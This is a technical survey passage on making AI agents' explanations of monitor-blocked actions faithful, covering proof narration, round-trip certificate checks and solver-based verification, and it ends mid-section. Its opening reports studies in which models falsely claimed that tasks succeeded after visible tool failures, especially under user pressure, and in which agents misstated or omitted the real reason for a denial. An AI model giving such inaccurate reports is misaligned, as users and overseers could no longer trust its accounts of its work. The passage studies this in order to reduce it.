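An explicit error does not always stop a model from claiming success when the user applies pressure. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 tasks in which a tool had visibly failed, including 20 permission denials. People then labeled 3,600 responses for false claims of success, such as "the tests pass" after the test program had crashed.

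| Instruction to the model | False claims of success | Useful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Be accurate and helpful | 22.8% | 74.9% |
| Also disclose limits and make no unsupported claims | 9.3% | 89.2% |
| Fill in status, evidence, limitation and next action | 0.8% | 98.8% |

Most of the false claims came from tasks where the user demanded a choice between fixed answers or asked the model to conceal the failure. With the basic instruction, the first three models tested falsely claimed success in 85% of the forced-choice tasks and almost never in neutral ones. The tasks also differed in content, so pressure from the user may not account for the whole difference. Zhu and colleagues give no separate figure for permission denials, and their two main measures do not test whether the stated reason for a denial was correct, so a response could pass both and still cite the wrong rule.

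In one run described in *Failure as a Process* (2026), a coding agent tried to use sudo, a command that grants administrator rights, and got an error because the system could not find the command. The agent concluded that it lacked permission, but sudo was not installed. An explanation based on that conclusion would have blamed a permission denial that never happened. False premises like this were the most common type of decisive error in the study's 1,184 failed runs.

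Conversely, an explanation can omit a real denial. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that an agent may answer a "why" question fluently without naming the privilege decision behind its behavior, which can mislead incident investigators. The airline agent in section 2 came close to this when it blamed a "system restriction" and did not mention that the user only had to confirm again.

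Sometimes the system gives the agent too little information to explain a refusal. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of public incidents with coding agents, describes a case where a user had authorized the deletion of certain files and folders, but the system rejected the commands with only the words "blocked by policy". In a related case, the user had agreed to a review, but the system rejected it because the consent had arrived through another task's output instead of directly from the user. The system kept that denial only in memory, so nobody could later check the agent's account against it.

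## How well language models explain a proof they are given

To explain why an action was blocked, a model needs more than the words "blocked by policy". If it receives the monitor's proof, it only has to put the reasons in the proof into words. Researchers have tested models on this task using proofs about cells, recipes and drones, and mathematical proofs written in Lean. The models' explanations were mostly faithful to the proof, but they often reported the wrong part of it.

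### Picking the steps that matter

Jobanputra, Kovtunova and colleagues (2025), in *ProofTeller*, tested nine models on 150 proofs produced by automated reasoners. There were 50 proofs in each of three domains, and each domain had an intended reader:

- Biology: how to classify a line of cells, for a tenth-grade student
- Recipes: allergens and whether a dish is vegan, for a sixth-grade student
- Drones: warnings during a flight, for the pilot monitoring the drone

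For each proof, a model had to pick up to three steps that contributed most to the conclusion, summarize the proof, and write a message of at most 15 to 20 words for the reader. Two graduate students did the same tasks without AI tools.

To compare the chosen steps, the researchers measured how far each one was from the conclusion. The conclusion has depth 0, and the depth d(s) of any other step s is the length of the longest path from the conclusion to s. Dividing by the depth of the deepest step gives a number between 0 and 1. For k chosen steps, the mean normalized depth is

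(1/k) × Σ d(sᵢ) / d_max

One of the drone proofs runs as follows, starting from the conclusion:

| Depth | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The warning level is 5 now |
| 1 | The warning level has been 5 for the last two seconds |
| 2 | The drone has been in a warning state for that time |
| 3 | There is a warning of drone damage |
| 4 | A rotor is damaged, and the drone is at risk of physical damage |
| 5 and deeper | The facts about propeller p1 and the drone's balance |

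The human annotator picked the drone damage warning and the damaged rotor, at depths 3 and 4. GPT-4o-mini and several other models picked the two steps about the warning level, at depths 0 and 1. If the deepest step were at depth 8, the annotator's picks would have a mean normalized depth of 0.44 and the models' picks 0.06.

The messages differed in the same way. The human-written message warned the pilot that propeller p1 had detached and the drone was unbalanced. SmolLM3-3B correctly wrote that "warningofdronedamage(d)" had triggered warning level 5, but its message didn't tell the pilot what was wrong with the drone.

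Across all three domains, people chose steps at a mean depth of about 0.4, and their choices covered nearly the whole range of depths. Most models chose steps close to the conclusion, which Jobanputra and colleagues call near-conclusion bias. People and models differed most in the drone domain, where people's mean depth was at least 0.5.

Depth measures only where in the proof a model picks its key steps. SmolLM3-3B, the smallest model, came closest to people's average depth, but it wrote the unhelpful message above and sometimes picked the conclusion itself as a key step. GPT-4.1-mini chose the same two steps as the human annotator in the propeller case.

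Part of the gap may also come from the instructions. An expert gave the students feedback on their first annotations, which made their choices of steps more similar. The models got no examples for this task, only a request for the steps that "contribute the most in deriving the final conclusion". The last inference is a defensible answer to that request, since the conclusion depends on it. A developer could define a key step more precisely, or have a program remove steps that only assign a warning level, but the study didn't test either.

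### How people rated the explanations

Five people rated the students' texts and those of four models on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Writer | Summary faithfulness | Summary coverage | Message faithfulness | Message coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 4.80 | 4.80 | 4.96 | 4.47 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4.00 | 4.60 | 4.24 | 4.33 |
| Mistral-3.2-24B | 3.86 | 4.63 | 4.11 | 4.19 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.00 | 3.84 | 4.44 | 3.46 |
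| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.76 | 3.65 | 3.67 | 3.69 |

For messages, a faithfulness score of 4 meant a minor paraphrase, and a score of 2 meant the message misstated a crucial fact. An average near 4 could come from minor paraphrases in every message or from serious errors in a few messages when many others were perfect. The second would be worse for customers, but the averages don't distinguish the two.

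Llama-3.3-70B had the most faithful messages of the four models and the lowest coverage. It often wrote fragments such as "Cell derivation from Mus musculus", which contain little that could be false.

Llama-3.1-8B repeatedly made the logical error of calling two classes "equivalent" when the proof showed only that one was a subclass of the other. A proof that every cell line of a certain type is a cancer cell line does not show that every cancer cell line is of that type. With the shop's rule 2, the same error would turn "refunds above 100 dollars need approval" into "only refunds above 100 dollars need approval". A customer would then expect any smaller refund to go through without approval, even if another rule required it.

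Automatic scores did not reveal this weakness, and those for Llama-3.1-8B's summaries were at or near the top. The scores measure how closely a text resembles the human version, so one wrong word hardly changes them, even when it reverses the logic.

GPT-4.1-mini and Mistral-3.2-24B covered more of the proof but copied technical terms from it, which made their summaries harder to read.

Jobanputra and colleagues also tested whether near-conclusion bias makes messages worse. An expert rated messages for 20 drone cases in which a model had picked steps near the conclusion. Three of the four models scored below their averages for appropriateness, because their messages often gave the warning level but left out a cause. Llama-3.3-70B dropped furthest, from 3.62 to 2.50. The fourth model, Mistral-3.2-24B, scored above its average. This is weak evidence at best, because the averages cover all three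 domains and drone proofs may be harder to explain. A better comparison would use drone messages from cases where the model had picked deeper steps.

A good message also doesn't show that the model used the proof. One of the recipe proofs shows that a bread is vegan because its ingredients, flour and water, are vegan. A model could write that from general knowledge. In the refund example, general knowledge leads to the 30-day answer. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) uses a test that could distinguish use of the proof from general knowledge. It gives models 200 algebraic proofs, about half of them with a deliberate error, and requires them to justify every step or identify exactly where the first mistake occurs. A model that ignored the proof would do badly on the altered ones.

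### Full proofs or minimal reasons

Section 5 recommended selecting the reasons before a model writes the explanation. The model could then receive a minimal set of facts and rules, either alone or with the steps that lead from them to the conclusion. In an extended abstract of *ProofTeller* (2026), Jobanputra and colleagues compared these two inputs by having GPT-4.1-mini and Mistral-3.2-24B write messages from each and asking seven experts which message was better.

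| Domain | Full proof better | Minimal set better | Tied or no majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 17.5% | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Recipes | 20.0% | 17.5% | 62.5% |
| Drones | 82.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% |

A full proof contains the minimal set, so in biology the additional steps made the messages worse, probably because a proof's intermediate steps replace specific facts with general concepts. Given the minimal set, a model explained that D-392MG cells are classed as cancer cell lines because they are immortal and serve as a model of the cancer glioblastoma. Given the full proof, it called them "cancer models" and left out glioblastoma. The abstract reports five experts' ratings for this pair, and all five preferred the specific version. The tendency to pick late steps may have contributed, because those steps no longer mention the type of cancer.

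A drone pilot needs the general concepts. The minimal set led to "Warning! Drone near rock at position x9y13 with high speed at current time". The full proof led to a warning that the drone was at risk of crashing into a rock ahead, because its intermediate steps had already derived the danger from the coordinates and speed.

The experts judged whether a message was concise and stated what happened and why. They did not judge whether it was faithful to the proof, so these percentages can't show which input leads to fewer false statements.

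The refund rules take one step each, so they are more like the recipes, where the choice of input rarely mattered. The company ownership chains in section 6 are closer to the drone proofs, because no single fact in them means much to a reader. A developer could supply the full proof and mark the facts that the text must include, though the study did not test this combination.

### Putting Lean proofs into words

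Mathematical proofs are a harder test because the text has to convey the whole argument. Hattrori and colleagues translate Lean proofs with a mixture of fixed rules and a language model, GPT-4.1-mini. Their method has five stages:

1. In advance, a language model writes plain-language descriptions of the theorems and definitions in Lean's libraries.
2. A program extracts each proof step from the Lean code, along with the theorems it uses and what remains to be proved before and after it.
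3. For each step, a program selects a template such as "By using [theorems], [goalsBefore] becomes [goalsAfter]". The model fills the slots with the help of the descriptions.
4. A program arranges the sentences in a tree, with the steps that prove an intermediate claim placed under that claim.
5. The model summarizes the lowest branches first and then combines the summaries until one text covers the whole proof.

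The first author graded 1,242 translated steps, giving each faulty step only its most serious type of error.

| Prompt contained | Correct | Wrong content | Missing content | Unneeded content | Lean notation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates and descriptions | 89.1% | 5.2% | 1.5% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Templates only | 83.1% | 8.1% | 4.5% | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| Descriptions only | 54.0% | 2.5% | 18.8% | 24.4% | 0.4% |
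| Neither | 53.2% | 3.5% | 18.4% | 24.5% | 0.3% |

Templates made the sentences much better overall but doubled the share that had wrong content. Without them, the model often left out the specific variables and theorems, so it had fewer chances to get them wrong. Llama-3.3-70B's short messages were more faithful for a similar reason.

Even in the best setting, a long proof is likely to contain errors. If 5.2% of steps have wrong content and errors are independent, a 20-step proof has about a 65% chance of containing at least one such step.

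In a separate test of the summaries, the researchers listed 108 key points that the texts should mention for 17 textbook proofs. Summarizing branch by branch captured 87 points fully and 11 partially, for a score of 85.7%. Summarizing all the steps at once scored only slightly lower, at 83.3%, but four of the 17 texts written this way contained serious inconsistencies or reasoning that was not in the original proof. The branch-by-branch texts had no significant deviations. The score hardly reflects this difference because it measures coverage, and a text can mention every key point and still include invented reasoning.

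In one example, the proof has to show that the greatest lower bound of the positive real numbers is 0, which means showing that it is at least 0 and at most 0. The text written in one pass proves that the bound is at most 0, then cites "the prior conclusion" for the other half, though it never proved that half. A reader who isn't checking closely will assume that the missing argument came earlier.

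This approach suits a monitor better than it suits mathematics. Hattrori and colleagues found it extremely time-consuming to write templates and examples for everything a Lean step can do, but a monitor has few kinds of steps. Their summaries of simple proofs also tended to keep trivial details, because those proofs go through fewer rounds of summarizing. Most blocked actions have simple proofs, so a program should remove the trivial steps first.

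### Stronger models and newer systems

The models in these tests were small or are outdated as of late 2026, so their error rates are probably higher than a current frontier model's would be. In Arunkumar's study (section 5), frontier models rarely left out a necessary reason for a denial unless there were many. They can still make transcription errors when they explain model checkers' certificates, as the next section describes. Most newer work on proofs doesn't measure how well models explain them to lay readers.

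In *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs*, Yang, Chen and Sattler (2026) gave models a conclusion and a list of axioms instead of a finished proof. The models had to pick the relevant axioms, simplify them and derive the conclusion in steps that a program could check. On a large medical terminology, o4-mini used the required format in 83% of cases, and 93% of those derivations were correct throughout. This suggests that a reasoning model can follow this kind of logic reliably, although the program checked derivations in formal notation, not prose.

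Irrelevant material hurt performance much more. With no examples or inference rules in the prompt, o4-mini produced a correct derivation in the right format in about 74% of cases when there was one irrelevant axiom for every relevant one, and in about 35% when there were 20. Rewriting the axioms in English made little difference to how well the model picked the relevant ones. A developer should therefore give the model only the rules and facts behind the block, rather than the whole policy.

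Solver proofs also contain irrelevant material. In *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?*, Xie and Wang (2026) show a 10,003-line z3 proof for a short program. Low-level steps, such as proving that an expression equals itself, make up 82% of the lines. Their system has a language model rewrite the proof as readable statements about the program. Other models check whether any important step is missing, another stage removes trivial statements, and the verification tool Verus checks the result. For the short program, this process added 82 lines.

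Verus can confirm that these statements are true, but not that z3 reached its result the same way. If the refund went through such a system, the card reason could replace the approval reason and still pass. Only the language models judge whether the new version covers the original proof.

*MerLean* (Ren, Li and Qi, 2026) describes a system in which Claude Opus 4.5 translates research papers on quantum computing into Lean and then translates the Lean code back into ordinary mathematical writing. The model doing the second translation does not see the paper, so it cannot copy the original wording. The resulting text highlights every assumption that Lean has not proved, as suggested in section 3 for holes in solver proofs. In one case, the text helped reveal that a definition in an unpublished paper lacked a condition its author had taken for granted. *MerLean* reports no score for how faithful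 the text is.

Hiding the original written policy from the model could also help a company's auditors. Suppose the formal rule contains the mistyped limit of 1,000 dollars from section 1. A model that sees only the rule will probably write "1,000 dollars", and an auditor who knows the policy can spot the error. If the model also sees the written policy, it may write "100 dollars", which would hide the error. *FormalTCS* (2026) gives the model both the verified proof and the original paper, but a human expert checks every draft against the paper.

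Other systems try to prevent particular errors through the prompt. The prompt in *AIProver* (2026) forbids any mention of Lean or its commands and asks for text precise enough that a person could reconstruct the formal proof. A ban does not always work, since Hattrori and colleagues also prohibited Lean expressions and still found some.

*Explorable Proofs* (2026) links a written proof to Lean code so that readers can try their own examples and see what each step does with them. In a study with 16 participants, those who used these features gave more correct and detailed answers about the proof than those who had the proof and a chatbot. A shop could similarly let a customer change the card or add an approval in a form and see whether the monitor would still block the refund, and the model could not get the answer wrong because the monitor would compute it.

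### Errors with the proof in view

The studies found five kinds of error that giving the model the proof does not prevent.

| Error | Example from the studies | Same error for the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong relation | Calling a subclass "equivalent" | "Only refunds above 100 dollars need approval." |
| Dropped cause | A drone warning that omits one of the causes | "A manager has to approve this refund." |
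| Wrong emphasis | Reporting warning level 5 instead of the propeller | "This refund violates our policy." |
| Leaked notation | "warningofdronedamage(d)" in a message to a pilot | "The refund fails because approved = false." |
| Added reasoning | An argument that the Lean proof does not contain | "The cards differ, so someone may have stolen your account." |

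## Checking an explanation against its certificate

A language model can misstate a proof even when given the whole proof, so a company may want to test each explanation before the customer reads it. A person couldn't compare the text with the certificate for thousands of blocks a day, but a program can check the text automatically. It can rebuild the certificate from the text, pass the text's claims to a solver, or change the facts that the text gives as reasons and run the decision again. It can also ask questions whose answers a model checker has already computed.

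### Rebuilding the certificate from the text

Rodriguez and colleagues trained two neural networks. One writes an explanation E from a certificate C, and the other rebuilds a certificate C′ from E alone. An ordinary program then compares the facts in C and C′. The formulas in section 1 require the facts in the explanation, which a program cannot easily extract from prose. The round trip uses the facts in the rebuilt certificate instead:

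soundness = |F(C) ∩ F(C′)| / |F(C′)|

coverage = |F(C) ∩ F(C′)| / |F(C)|

Each fact pairs a role with a value, such as "third state in the path: CollateralCheck". An explanation passes as sound only if the rebuilt certificate contains no wrong facts.

In one example, a failed k-induction proof has the base states ComplianceGate, AuditTrail and RegCheck and the step states TransactionLog and FinalApproval. The explanation listed RegCheck as a step state instead of TransactionLog. A search for unknown names would find nothing wrong, because RegCheck occurs in the certificate. The round trip caught the error because the rebuilt certificate had RegCheck in the wrong role.

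The writing network can copy names directly from the certificate. For each word w, it combines two probability distributions:

P(w) = p · P_vocab(w) + (1 − p) · P_copy(w)

P_vocab covers the network's whole vocabulary, and P_copy covers only what is in the certificate. For each word, the network computes p, the weight it gives P_vocab. In practice, p is close to 0 for state names and close to 1 for the English around them. Copying names from the certificate prevents misspellings, but the network can still put a correct name in the wrong place, as it did with RegCheck.

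The certificates came from compliance processes at financial firms, with 207 named states such as KYCVerification. The networks trained on 5,841 examples. The test set had 420 certificates, 35 in each of 12 categories (six certificate types, each split into yes and no verdicts). For comparison, four language models took the writing and rebuilding roles in all 16 combinations.

| System | Sound explanations |
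|---|---|
| Networks, best single decoding | 61.7% |
| Networks, best decoding for each category | 78.6% |
| Networks, selecting from 37 decodings | 90.0% |
| Networks, unseen templates | 82.4% |
| Best of 16 language model pairs | 76.1% |

A decoding is one way of turning the network's probabilities into text, so different decodings can produce different explanations of the same certificate.

Of the 42 explanations that failed at the 90.0% setting, 20 gave a state the wrong role, 14 left out states, and 8 described the structure wrongly, for example by calling a loop the path that leads to it. An omission can reduce soundness as well as coverage, because it can shift later states into the wrong positions. In 33 of the 42 failures, only one fact was wrong.

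### What the 90% depends on

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that trained specialist networks outperform general language models on this task, but their figures support this only weakly. With one attempt per certificate, the best language model pair led the networks 76.1% to 61.7%. The networks overtook it only when a program could choose among many versions of each explanation.

For half of the categories (reachability paths, inductive invariants and pairs of requirements that must hold together), the program chose the version whose rebuilt certificate had the highest coverage. The same rebuilt certificate then determined whether the explanation passed. This favors text that the second network reads well, which may not be the most faithful. In the other categories, the program used a single decoding chosen in advance on separate data.

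The language models had no such search. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the models could have been given one, but argue that it would be impractical. By their estimate, 37 attempts would take a language model about 370 seconds and cost 74 cents per certificate, while the networks need 0.185 seconds and no paid service. This is a good argument about time and money, but it doesn't show which system would be more accurate. A language model could also stop at the first version that passes. If attempts were independent, a pair with a 76.1% pass rate would have a 94% chance of passing within two attempts. The real figure would probably be lower, since some certificates are harder than others.

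Some of the language models' errors would also not mislead anyone. In the one failure that the paper shows in full, the program rejected the explanation because the model wrote "CounterPartyExposure" instead of "CounterpartyExposure". The models also left out states and confused their roles, but the paper doesn't report how many failures were as trivial as the capitalization error.

A more basic problem is that the training text came from 48 templates, and the templates did better on this test than the network that learned to imitate them. When the second network read template text directly, it rebuilt certificates without wrong facts 96.4% of the time. Rodriguez and colleagues object that templates are inflexible because someone has to write new ones for each type of certificate. But their network also learned from templates, and when they removed the reference text during a later stage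 of training, the system collapsed within one or two passes through the data.

The 82.4% comes from training on three of the four templates in each category and testing on the fourth. This test is less demanding than it sounds because the writing network starts from the certificate, which does not change with the template.

### When the reader repairs the text

Rodriguez and colleagues describe 90.0% as a lower bound on the share of faithful explanations, because the second network sometimes misreads a faithful one. It is a lower bound only if the network never rebuilds a correct certificate from a faulty explanation. To test whether the network relied on the text, they damaged the explanations before giving them to it.

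| Damage to the text | Explanations that still passed |
|---|---|
| None | 259 of 420 |
| Two state names swapped | 72 of 420 |
| Words in random order | 26 of 420 |
| Content replaced by random words | 0 of 420 |

The test makes it unlikely that the two networks had developed a private code, which can happen when networks train together. It is less conclusive about repairs. Some of the 72 swaps were probably harmless, because the order of states doesn't matter in an invariant or a bounded proof, and explanations of those two kinds made up 109 of the 259 that passed undamaged. The other swaps may be repairs. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that they cannot fully rule out that the networks adapted to each other.

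A language model is probably more likely than a small network to repair a mistake, because it has seen so much ordinary text and can guess what the writer meant. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on how to limit this. The tool checks whether a formal specification matches a requirement written in English. One model translates the specification into English without seeing the requirement, and a second model compares the two English texts. In one case, the requirement was to remove the first element of a list, but the specification removed the last. The blind translation described a list with "all elements except the last one", which made the mismatch obvious.

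The test used 3,234 pairs in four formal languages. The score averages the share of faithful pairs accepted and the share of faulty pairs rejected. The tool scored between 87.9% and 93.1%, depending on the language, while a single model that saw both sides and had the same hints scored between 83.0% and 88.9%. Letting the translator see the requirement lowered the score by 0.8 to 3.0 points, and letting the second model see the specification lowered it by 1.4 to 4.5 points. Separating the steps helped weak models most, and the strongest model gained nothing from it in a version where the second model also saw the specification.

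For a blocked refund, the model that rebuilds the certificate from the explanation should not see the original certificate or the order record. Otherwise, it may fill in facts that the explanation leaves out.

### A round trip for the refund

A shop could use a language model as the reader. The model uses the explanation to fill in which rules the refund broke on a form, and a program compares the completed form with the certificate.

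| Explanation | Reader's form | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "We only give refunds within 30 days, and that period is over." | Rule 3 | Caught: the certificate does not list rule 3 |
| "A refund above 100 dollars needs a manager's approval, and no manager has approved this one." | Rule 2 | Caught if the shop requires full coverage |
| "The refund would go to the wrong card. Refunds below 100 dollars need a manager's approval, and this one for 180 dollars has none." | Rules 1 and 2 | Missed: the reader corrects "below" to "above" |
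| "The refund failed the source and authorization checks." | Rules 1 and 2 | Missed: the customer may not understand the terms |
| "Criminals often send refunds to a different card, as in this case. The manager's approval is also missing." | Rules 1 and 2 | Missed: the form has no place for the hint of fraud |

A more detailed form would help with the "below" error. If it asked for the exact wording of each condition, the reader would have to copy "below 100 dollars", and the program could compare that with the rule.

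A second copy of the model that wrote "source and authorization checks" is likely to interpret the phrase as intended, because it shares the first copy's conventions. In Rodriguez and colleagues' test, pairs that used the same language model for both roles averaged 73.7%, compared with 69.7% for mixed pairs. They suggest that each model has its own conventions for explanations, which other models do not always follow. A different model is therefore a better reader for checking the explanation, although it may still understand more than a customer would.

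The hint of fraud goes undetected because the comparison covers only facts that have a place in the certificate. The second network in the original system has the same limitation, since it can output only state names and structural markers. A language model could also list every statement that does not fit the form, and the program could then reject the text or send it to a person. Emphasis is harder to check, because an explanation with three sentences on the approval and half a sentence on the card produces the same form as a balanced one.

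Researchers who use round trips to check translations into logic are similarly cautious. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) treats agreement as necessary but not sufficient, and *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) warns that a successful round trip does not always reliably indicate a correct translation. Agreement is not strictly necessary either when the reader is imperfect, because a correct explanation can fail the check, as 3.6% of the reference explanations did with the second network.

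When an explanation fails, the program can identify the wrong facts in its feedback to the model. Clark and Katz measured how much this kind of feedback helps a model repair its translations into logic. Repairs succeeded 4.8% of the time without feedback, 22.8% with it, and 62.6% when the feedback also included the closest correct formula. The program checking an explanation can always supply the correct facts because it has the certificate.

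### Checking the claims with a solver

A program can also translate the explanation's claims into logic and have a solver check them against the rules. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) did this for CalFresh, California's food assistance program, whose letters to applicants must give the legal basis for each decision. OpenAI's o1, a language model, translated the regulations into rules with citations, then translated the reasons in each letter using the same vocabulary. An SMT solver checked whether the rules, the reasons, the facts of the case and the decision could all be true at once.

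In one case, a county's letter ended a man's benefits because his income exceeded the limit for a household of one. His income was $2,678.41 a month, and the limit in the formal case file was $2,082. The solver returned "satisfiable", so the letter was consistent with the law. The researchers then changed the decision to "eligible" and kept the reason the same. The solver returned "unsatisfiable", and its unsat core identified the regulation on income limits.

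The evaluation used 50 cases from the state's public record of appeals, plus a faulty version of each with the decision reversed. The solver gave the expected result in about 98% of the tests, but it was less precise about which regulation was involved. Its score for identifying the right regulation ranged from 0.51 for income cases to 0.83 for citizenship cases, where 1 is perfect.

Reversing the decision creates an error that most readers would notice, because nobody expects a letter to approve benefits on the ground that the applicant earns too much. The test therefore provides little evidence about detecting plausible false reasons. The translations may also share mistakes, since the same model translated the regulations and the letters.

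"Satisfiable" is also a weak result, since it means only that nothing in the letter contradicts the law or the facts. The appeal record in the example mentions two income limits, 1,354 dollars and, for some households, 2,082 dollars. The letter's reason did not give a figure. The man's income was above both limits, so the solver would accept the reason with either limit, but he would need the figure to check the decision himself.

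A solver can also test whether the stated reasons and the rules together imply the block. The refund needs both tests:

| Explanation | Consistent with the rules and facts? | Do its reasons imply the block? |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day answer | No | Yes |
| "The order is 12 days old, so the refund is not allowed." | Yes | No |
| Approval answer | Yes | Yes |
| Two-rule answer | Yes | Yes |

An order age of more than 30 days would be enough to block the refund, so only a check against the facts shows that the 30-day answer is wrong. If the facts didn't include the order date, the answer would pass both tests. The solver accepts the approval answer even with all the facts, so finding the missing card requires a certificate that lists every violation.

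Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, tested whether an explanation implies its conclusion. In one example, the premise is that a man and a woman are sitting on a park bench, and the conclusion is that there are people outside. The explanation was "A man and woman are at the park." A model translated the premise, explanation and conclusion into logic, but the proof assistant Isabelle could not complete the proof because nothing stated that people at a park are outside. The model then used the failed step as feedback to revise the explanation, a process that could repeat for up to ten rounds.

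The study used 100 examples from each of three datasets. With the best model, DeepSeek-V3, Isabelle accepted 41%, 17% and 7% of the explanations before revision and 95%, 90% and 73% after.

An accepted proof can still rest on a bad translation. The full system includes a step that corrects quantifier errors, such as "all" in place of "some". Without this step, acceptance rates hardly changed, at 96%, 93% and 70%. But when people examined a sample of the translations made without it, they found quantifier errors in 16%, 35% and 38% of them. Isabelle cannot detect these errors because a formula with the wrong quantifier is still well-formed.

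This method would be risky for blocked actions, because the prover takes the explanation's sentences as axioms. An explanation that said "The order is more than 30 days old" would prove that the refund must be blocked, even if the order were newer. Quan and colleagues check the axioms for contradictions, but this would catch the error only if the axioms included the actual order date. Rewriting an explanation until a proof succeeds is also unsafe here, because the model could replace the real reason with any other reason that implies the block.

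### Changing the stated reasons

If an explanation gives the real reasons for a decision, removing those reasons should change the decision. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) uses this as a test for systems that match patients to clinical trials. A language model edited the patient's record so that the stated reasons for rejection no longer applied, a second model discarded faulty edits, and the matching system decided again.

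Systems that relied on a language model for the decision often rejected the patient again. The share of decisions that changed ranged from 26.6% to 65.0% across systems. Asking one system to list every change needed for eligibility raised its share only from 48.9% to 57.7%. A clinician who reviewed a sample judged about 80% of the edits valid, so faulty edits may explain some of the failures. As with the counterfactual edits in section 7, a decision can also stay the same because the explanation included a true reason but left out others.

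The paper's own system, VERDICT, has a solver make the decision:

1. Language models translate the trial's criteria and the patient's record into logic. They mark each condition as observed in the record, assumed under a policy for missing data, or unresolved.
2. An SMT solver decides whether the patient is eligible.
3. A MaxSMT solver, which satisfies as many constraints as it can when they conflict, treats the trial's criteria as fixed and keeps as many of the patient's facts as possible. For a rejected patient, the facts it has to give up are what must change.
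4. A language model puts the decision, the assumptions and the necessary changes into words.

The third step finds one of the smallest correction sets described in section 5. For the refund, it would return either the card and the approval or the card and the amount. If a change involves a number, VERDICT reports the requirement instead of the solver's example value, because the solver may return any value that works. For the amount, it would report "at most 100 dollars" instead of, say, "37 dollars".

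Changing these facts is certain to change the solver's decision. This guarantee applies only to the formal version of the case, so it does not cover errors in translating the record or in the final wording. No program compares the finished text with the solver's output, so VERDICT would still benefit from a round-trip check.

Having a solver decide did not reduce accuracy. On 363 patient-trial pairs from a public benchmark, VERDICT scored 0.828 with GPT-5-mini, and the best system without a solver scored 0.776 (1 is perfect). The researchers attributed only 10 of VERDICT's 59 disagreements with the benchmark to errors in translating the criteria, and 31 to different assumptions about missing information. This is a good reason to show assumptions in the explanation. The refund template in section 6 does so with "we have no record", so the customer knows that an approval might exist elsewhere.

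A clinician compared VERDICT's explanations with those of two other systems, on 16 cases each, without knowing which system had written which explanation. Against the first system, the clinician preferred VERDICT in 13 cases and the other system in none. Against the second, the clinician preferred VERDICT in 11 cases and the other system in three. These preferences come from one person making 32 comparisons, and they measure how useful the explanations seem, not whether they are faithful (section 1).

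With a formal monitor, a program can change the stated facts and run the monitor again, so no model has to edit a record. Arunkumar's program did much the same with formal policies (section 5).

### Questions with known answers

Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, test whether a model understands a situation well enough to explain decisions in it. In one of their seven environments, an agent crosses slippery ice to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The model checker Storm computes the best possible chance of reaching the goal from every square and after every move. A program then asks a language model questions such as these and grades the answers automatically:

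- Which move is best here, and which is worst?
- Which of these two squares is safer?
- Does every successful route pass through this square?
- Is any of these squares a dead end, from which the agent can no longer reach the goal?

The program favors questions that should be hard. For the best move, it scores each square by

δ = 1 − (number of best moves) / (number of available moves)

and picks the squares with the highest scores. If one of four moves is best, δ is 0.75, and if all four are equally good, δ is 0. For questions that compare two squares, it picks pairs with nearly equal values.

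| Model | Hard questions | Random questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Random answers | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.43 | 0.55 |

Selecting the questions had only a small effect on their difficulty. In 220 comparisons, the selected questions were harder than random ones in 75, easier in 61, and equally hard in 84. The environment mattered more. Qwen3.5 answered almost everything correctly in a river-crossing puzzle but scored 0.59 on a scheduling task, where random answers scored 0.53.

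These scores measure how well a model works out the facts an explanation would need. The models answered in a fixed format, so the study did not test finished explanations. A model that has the certificate doesn't need to work out those facts, so the results are more relevant to an agent that has to guess why the monitor blocked it.

A program could use the same idea to test a finished explanation. It would give the explanation to a reader that has not seen the policy, ask the reader what would happen if the customer changed something, and grade the answers by running the monitor.

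The choice of questions matters. The refund depends on four yes-or-no facts, which gives 16 possible cases, and the rules block 13 of them. A reader who always answered "blocked" would get 13 right. So would a reader who understood the two-rule answer perfectly but had never heard of the 30-day limit. Gross and Spieker avoid a similar problem by balancing the yes and no cases in some of their question types. For the refund, it is better to ask about changes the customer might actually make:

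| Change | Monitor | Prediction from the 30-day answer | From the approval answer | From the two-rule answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card A | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Approval | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| Card A and approval | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |

Only the two-rule answer leads to three correct predictions. Arunkumar's strongest judges did well on a similar question, whether the request would go through if the person changed the facts named (section 5). But a model reader is unlikely to skip half a sentence about the card, so testing whether an explanation's emphasis misleads customers would require asking people the same questions.

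## Having a program, not the model, state the verdict

The checks in section 9 test an explanation after a language model has written it. A company can avoid having to check the part that says whether the action is allowed by having a program print it, since the program already has the verdict. Huang and Deng prove that any program that can catch every wrong yes-or-no conclusion can also print the right one.

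### From the question to the answer

Their model follows a yes-or-no question q to an answer a:

q → φ → (v, c) → v → a

Here φ is the formula, v is the solver's verdict and c is its certificate, which a checker confirms before narration. A language model does the first step, formalization, and the last, narration. These are the unreliable steps because the model may translate or narrate differently each time.

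A fixed rule, ρ, converts the verdict into the correct conclusion. In section 3, the solver assumed that the refund was allowed and looked for a contradiction, so

ρ(unsatisfiable) = blocked

ρ(satisfiable) = allowed

Asking the solver a different question can reverse this rule. A developer has to work out the right rule only once, but a model that describes the solver's output has to get it right every time.

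The answer may contain a restated verdict, such as "the solver returned unsatisfiable", and a conclusion, such as "so the refund is blocked". Writing ê(a) for the conclusion, narration is faithful if

ê(a) = ρ(v)

### Why checking the restated verdict is not enough

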